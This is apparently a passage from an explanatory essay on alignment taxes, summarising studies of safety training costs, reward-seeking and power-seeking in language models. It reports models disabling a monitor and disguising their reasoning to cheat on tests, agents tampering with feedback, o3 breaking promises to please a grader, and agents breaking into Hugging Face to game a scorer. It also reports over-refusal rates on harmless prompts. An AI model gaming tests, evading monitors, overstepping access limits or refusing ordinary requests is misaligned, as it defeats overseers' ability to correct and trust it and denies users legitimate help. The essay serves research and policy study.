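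An experiment with three language models shows the same division: the transformed goal removed nearly all resistance to oversight but didn't reduce cheating. Hudson gave the models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. Models that knew how to disable the monitor did so 73% of the time when their goal was simply to pass, and 1% of the time when the prompt described the transformed goal instead. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. But they still cheated in 92% of cases, compared with 87% under the original goal. The experiment changed only the models' instructions, so it doesn't show how well training would instil the goal.

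Hudson extends the method to agents that create other agents, by penalizing the creation of any that would resist correction. This requires designers to know which actions create such agents. They can recognize some of these actions, such as training a neural network on an uncorrected goal, but Hudson doesn't completely define them.

### Separating feedback from action

Hudson's models still cheated because they had an incentive to raise their score illegitimately. *Decoupled approval* can weaken a related incentive to corrupt feedback. In ordinary training from approval, a person rates the action the agent takes. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), the agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, which it samples separately.

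Suppose an agent chooses equally often between working, which deserves an approval of 0.7, and tampering, which deserves 0 but makes the feedback read 1. With ordinary approval, tampering receives 1 and working receives 0.7, so training reinforces tampering. With decoupled approval, the agent asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, so it tampers with half the feedback on each action. Feedback on working then averages (0.7 + 1)/2 = 0.85 and feedback on tampering averages (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so training reinforces working.

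This calculation assumes that tampering raises all feedback to the same level. If the agent could arrange for tampering to receive 1 and working to receive 0 whenever it tampered, average feedback would be 0.5 for tampering and 0.35 for working, and training would reinforce tampering again. Permanent tampering is also a problem because once every rating is 1, feedback no longer distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

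As with MONA, the main drawback is that a good long-term plan gets no approval if people fail to recognize that it is good. The paper's experiments avoided this problem because the approval came from another agent's network, which served as the ideal for both doing the task and avoiding tampering. On a task that nobody has yet learned to do well, people would have to judge the plans themselves.

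## Costs measured in language models

Researchers have measured alignment taxes in language models for years by testing the same model before and after safety training. Most of these tests concern harmful answers to users, not takeover, but they still indicate how large a tax can be and how much it depends on the training method and on which losses are counted.

### From small losses to a bonus

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a version of GPT-3 trained on people's ratings of its answers. This training slightly lowered some scores on standard language tests. The paper calls this kind of loss an alignment tax and warns that developers may not adopt a technique with a high one. Training the largest model on feedback took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself.

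*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) more systematically measured the loss caused by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using common-sense questions and reading comprehension. The best remedy it found was to average the model's parameters from before training with those from after it.

The loss may also depend on a model's size. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a 2022 study in which Anthropic trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on human feedback. The small models got worse at standard language tests, but those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on nearly all of them. Models that specialized in programming also got better at it after the training.

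### The safety tax on reasoning models

Larger losses appeared in models that reason at length before answering. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. It compared two sets of refusals. In one, the reasoning before each refusal was always the sentence "I should not answer this question!" In the other, each refusal followed long reasoning about the request. The researchers then measured accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

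| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before it was trained to reason. Training on reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by only 7 points but eliminated about half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this training sequence.

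Huang and colleagues' results for two other models suggest that the method matters a great deal. Training on reasoned refusals lowered the science test score of one model, which had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, by only 1 point. Another model lost 8 points without becoming any safer, as its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The training on short refusals was also unusually blunt, since all 1,000 examples taught the model to stop thinking immediately and none showed it a question worth thinking about. The researchers used only supervised training, in which a model imitates examples, and they note that reinforcement learning might give different results.

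Later methods reduced the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while the model is trained for safety. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step, they computed one change to the parameters that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflicted, they removed the part of the safety change that would make reasoning worse. For example, if the safety change pointed south-east and the reasoning change pointed north, they kept only the eastward part of the safety change.

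After the training, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell only slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8. On one set of prompts designed to get around safety training, its share of safe responses rose from 53% to 98%. But it also refused 48% of harmless prompts that superficially resembled harmful ones, up from 5%. When Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts to the training, the refusal rate fell to 22%, and the model became slightly less safe. A mathematics test doesn't detect these refusals because none of its questions look dangerous, so training can reduce a model's usefulness much more than it reduces benchmark scores.

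### A geometric definition

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical definition that might predict such losses before training. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a list of d numbers, which defines a point in a d-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. Safety training moves the representation by at most some distance B, because of the KL penalty. If the angle between the safety direction and a capability direction is α, the largest possible gain in safety is

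ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²),

where ΔC is the change in capability.

When the safety and capability directions are 90 degrees apart, the model can gain the full amount of safety, B, without any change in capability. At 120 degrees, the directions partly oppose each other, so gaining the full B lowers capability by 0.5B. If the model gains only 0.87B of safety, its capability doesn't change.

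With several capabilities, Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies in the space the capability directions span. For a single capability, τ = cos²α, which is 0.25 at both 120 and 60 degrees, even though at 60 degrees gaining the full B of safety raises capability by 0.5B. So τ measures how strongly safety and capability are linked, and only the sign of cos α determines whether gaining safety lowers or raises capability. By the equation above, a rate of 1 means that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability only if the two directions are opposed, though Young describes it without this condition.

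Young then divides the rate into two parts:

τ = τ₀ + R(d).

R(d) arises because a model has to fit many features into d dimensions, so unrelated ones overlap by accident. If the directions of m unrelated capabilities are random, R(d) is about m/d. For 100 capabilities, it is about 0.1 when d is 1,000 and 0.01 when d is 10,000. R(d) would therefore be smaller in larger models, unless the number of capabilities grew as fast as d.

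The other part, τ₀, doesn't shrink, because it comes from overlap in the tasks themselves. Young suggests that writing persuasively and writing manipulatively both require a model of the reader's beliefs, and that making a medicine and making a poison require some of the same knowledge of chemistry. If gathering resources for an honest project and for a takeover draws on the same knowledge, that overlap would also belong to τ₀.

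No experiments have tested the theory yet. Young proposes plotting the tax on each task for models of increasing size, to see which taxes approach zero and which level off above zero. The equations apply only to small changes and to average behaviour, so they don't cover a user who deliberately searches for a way past the safeguards. They also take the safety direction as given, so if that direction represents polite refusal, a low tax shows only that polite refusal reduces capability very little.

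### Can the tax be negative?

Some alignment researchers argue that developers should look for methods with a negative tax, which make a system both safer and more capable. Their main example is training on human feedback, which makes leading models less toxic and much more useful than models that only continue text. Companies adopted it mostly because customers preferred the results. If more safety methods also made models more useful, companies would adopt them to compete.

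Critics reply that the example combines two kinds of training, because the people who rate answers reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. If they rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable and would refuse less, so training for harmlessness may still reduce performance. Similarly, an agent that thinks through the consequences of its actions may perform better, but checking for both ethical and practical problems takes slightly longer than checking only for practical ones.

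Another objection is that safety research might improve AI on average and still leave a dangerous system easier to build than a safe one. A developer might also have gained more capability by spending the same money on something else. Finally, training on human feedback teaches a model to avoid actions that people recognize as bad, which may hide problems instead of solving them.

Defenders of the idea of a negative tax accept that some trade-offs will remain, and claim only that certain methods improve the whole range of available choices. In MONA's programming experiment, for example, the restricted agent wrote better programs than the one that had learned to cheat. A negative tax seems most likely where ordinary training would teach a system to exploit its reward.

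### What a refusal score leaves out

Few of these studies measure anything close to a takeover incentive. One of Huang and colleagues' example questions is a request for "the f word in Spanish", and a correct answer counts as harmful. A model can learn to decline such questions without changing how far ahead it plans or where it expects its reward to come from. The capability tests are also mostly short problems with known answers. The figures therefore don't show how much capability an agent would lose if developers shortened its horizon, restricted it to imitation or made it pessimistic.

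More relevant evidence comes from reinforcement learning on long tasks, since two of the three main measures would restrict or replace it. If this training produced most of the recent progress, giving it up would sacrifice a lot of capability, but keeping it would be dangerous if it also makes models seek reward or power.

### How much reinforcement learning has added

The evaluation organization METR measures progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reach up to 27 hours and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. A time horizon isn't a planning horizon, because a model with a discount factor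 near 0 could finish a 27-hour task if an overseer's approval guided each step.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

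The uneven pattern of progress suggests that reinforcement learning contributed a lot. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on a test whose format developers hadn't targeted with reinforcement learning, though it had too little earlier data to be sure.

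This pattern doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers also used larger models and better data over the same period. Studies that compare models before and after such training have reached different conclusions. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, one study found that reinforcement learning makes a model find correct answers more reliably but adds no fundamentally new ways of reasoning. Another found that with long enough training and periodic resets, models discover strategies that the original model lacked.

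The disagreement affects how much capability designers would lose by staying with imitation. Suppose an imitator solves a problem 5% of the time. Sixty independent attempts will include a correct one about 95% of the time, so designers who can check answers could do without reinforcement learning by using more computation. But if a task requires 20 decisions in a row and the imitator gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. Unless designers can check its work along the way, repeated attempts won't replace reinforcement learning. Giving up reinforcement learning therefore probably loses the most capability on long tasks.

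Imitation can also transfer some of the gains. In the study by Huang and colleagues, training a model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs raised its score on the science test from 40.4% to 55.6%. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on the fact that no person has ever taken over the world, so it doesn't apply to a model that imitates another AI.

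### Reward-seeking and power-seeking during training

Two studies from 2026 followed models through training, and their results suggest different conclusions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its work. This is hard to observe because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

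The researchers therefore made two copies of each model and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, for an early and a late version of OpenAI's model o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

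| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 programming evaluations, the models also followed the grader's supposed preferences about coding style more as training went on. Their response to conflicts that didn't involve a grader, such as those between users and developers, changed comparatively little. So reinforcement learning seems to have made the model specifically more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences, not just more likely to believe the documents.

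The argument about the box and the camera depends on trained agents pursuing reward, and this study is some of the best available evidence on whether they do. It weakens the objection that training merely selects for useful habits. But it doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval in itself from one that uses approval to protect some other goal, and breaking a promise to finish a task is much less extreme than seizing control of the grader.

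In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for signs of power-seeking in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a smaller model whose developers released many intermediate versions. They gave 16 of these versions the same 76 scenarios about evading shutdown, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour and similar topics, and used another language model to judge the responses. The share of responses that showed power-seeking reasoning was 25.0% after imitation training. It rose to 38.2% after training on preferences between answers and to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% by the end.

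In this model, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers ended with less apparent power-seeking than imitation did. The evidence is limited. Changing one response would move the result by 1.3 percentage points, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of responses on average and 55% at the early peak. The scenarios also tested only what the model wrote, not what it did when power was available.

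The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a model could become more attentive to its grader and also write less about escaping shutdown, particularly if it has learned what graders reward. Any such score may also be too reassuring if the model can recognize a test.

*SysAdmin* (2026) examined actions instead, by giving leading models system administration tasks that offered chances to gain power. A judging model flagged power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks, and correcting for the judge's errors lowered this rate. The test easily detected power-seeking when researchers explicitly directed the models to seek power, so the low rate isn't simply a failure of measurement. But the study didn't compare these models with versions that had no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show what that training contributes to power-seeking.

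One example outside such tests occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. In a summary of that report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents put days of work into getting the scorer to accept cheats.

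That motive resembles the one in the camera example, since the agents targeted the process that produced their score instead of the task. They showed no sign of wanting control for its own sake, but the argument about takeover doesn't require that. One incident can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the behaviour, though, and a test that asks agents to break into computers makes break-ins more likely anyway.

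### Whether developers will pay

METR's doubling time gives a rough way to convert a capability loss into a delay. If a safety measure halved a model's time horizon, its developer would be about 3.6 months behind an equally skilled rival. If the measure cut the time horizon by 90%, the delay would be about a year. These figures assume that the measure doesn't slow later progress. If it capped what a system could do, the developer would fall further behind every month.

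A company might accept a delay of a few weeks to avoid an accident or a lawsuit, but it would probably lose most of its customers if the delay lasted a year. Jakub Kraus, who interviewed Cohen for the Center for AI Policy, asked him about this problem with his boxed agent. Kraus expected that without outside intervention, business pressure would lead companies to build systems without such constraints.

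Law can change this by imposing the same loss of capability on every competitor. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 *Science* paper, Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed barring developers from building dangerously capable long-term planning agents. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. Long-horizon reinforcement learners are the main example. The ban would cover only agents capable of escaping human control, and lawmakers could relax it once researchers knew how to verify that such an agent was safe.

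The case for a ban instead of a safety test is that no valid test may exist. Testers can't give an agent a real opportunity to take over, because it might succeed. They could simulate one, but an agent that recognized the simulation would have reason to behave well until its release. Cohen warned that such tests could work for years, on every system available, and then fail on the first system able to recognize the simulation.

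Regulators would need to identify dangerous agents before anyone builds them. Cohen suggested listing the capabilities that would let an agent escape control and estimating the computing power and kind of training needed to produce those capabilities. Systems that used less computing power would be exempt, and so would pure imitators of people, however capable. He called computing power a crude measure and accepted that the ban would block some harmless agents. He said some of the long-term planning agents possible in theory would be "not only benign but magnificent", but nobody knows how to build them or tell them apart from the rest.

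The ban would therefore greatly reduce usefulness for the sake of safety, like the crude ban on novelty. It would also have to apply in other countries, or developers there would gain the advantage that domestic ones gave up. Cohen suggested treaties with verification, and restrictions on the necessary hardware for countries that wouldn't agree.

The exemption for imitators has become harder to apply since 2024. In that year's interview, Cohen described language models as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose strength came from imitating human text. That description probably no longer fits the leading models, because their training now includes much more reinforcement learning. Regulators would have to decide how much reinforcement learning a model can undergo, or how much it can copy from another model trained that way, before it no longer counts as an imitator of people.
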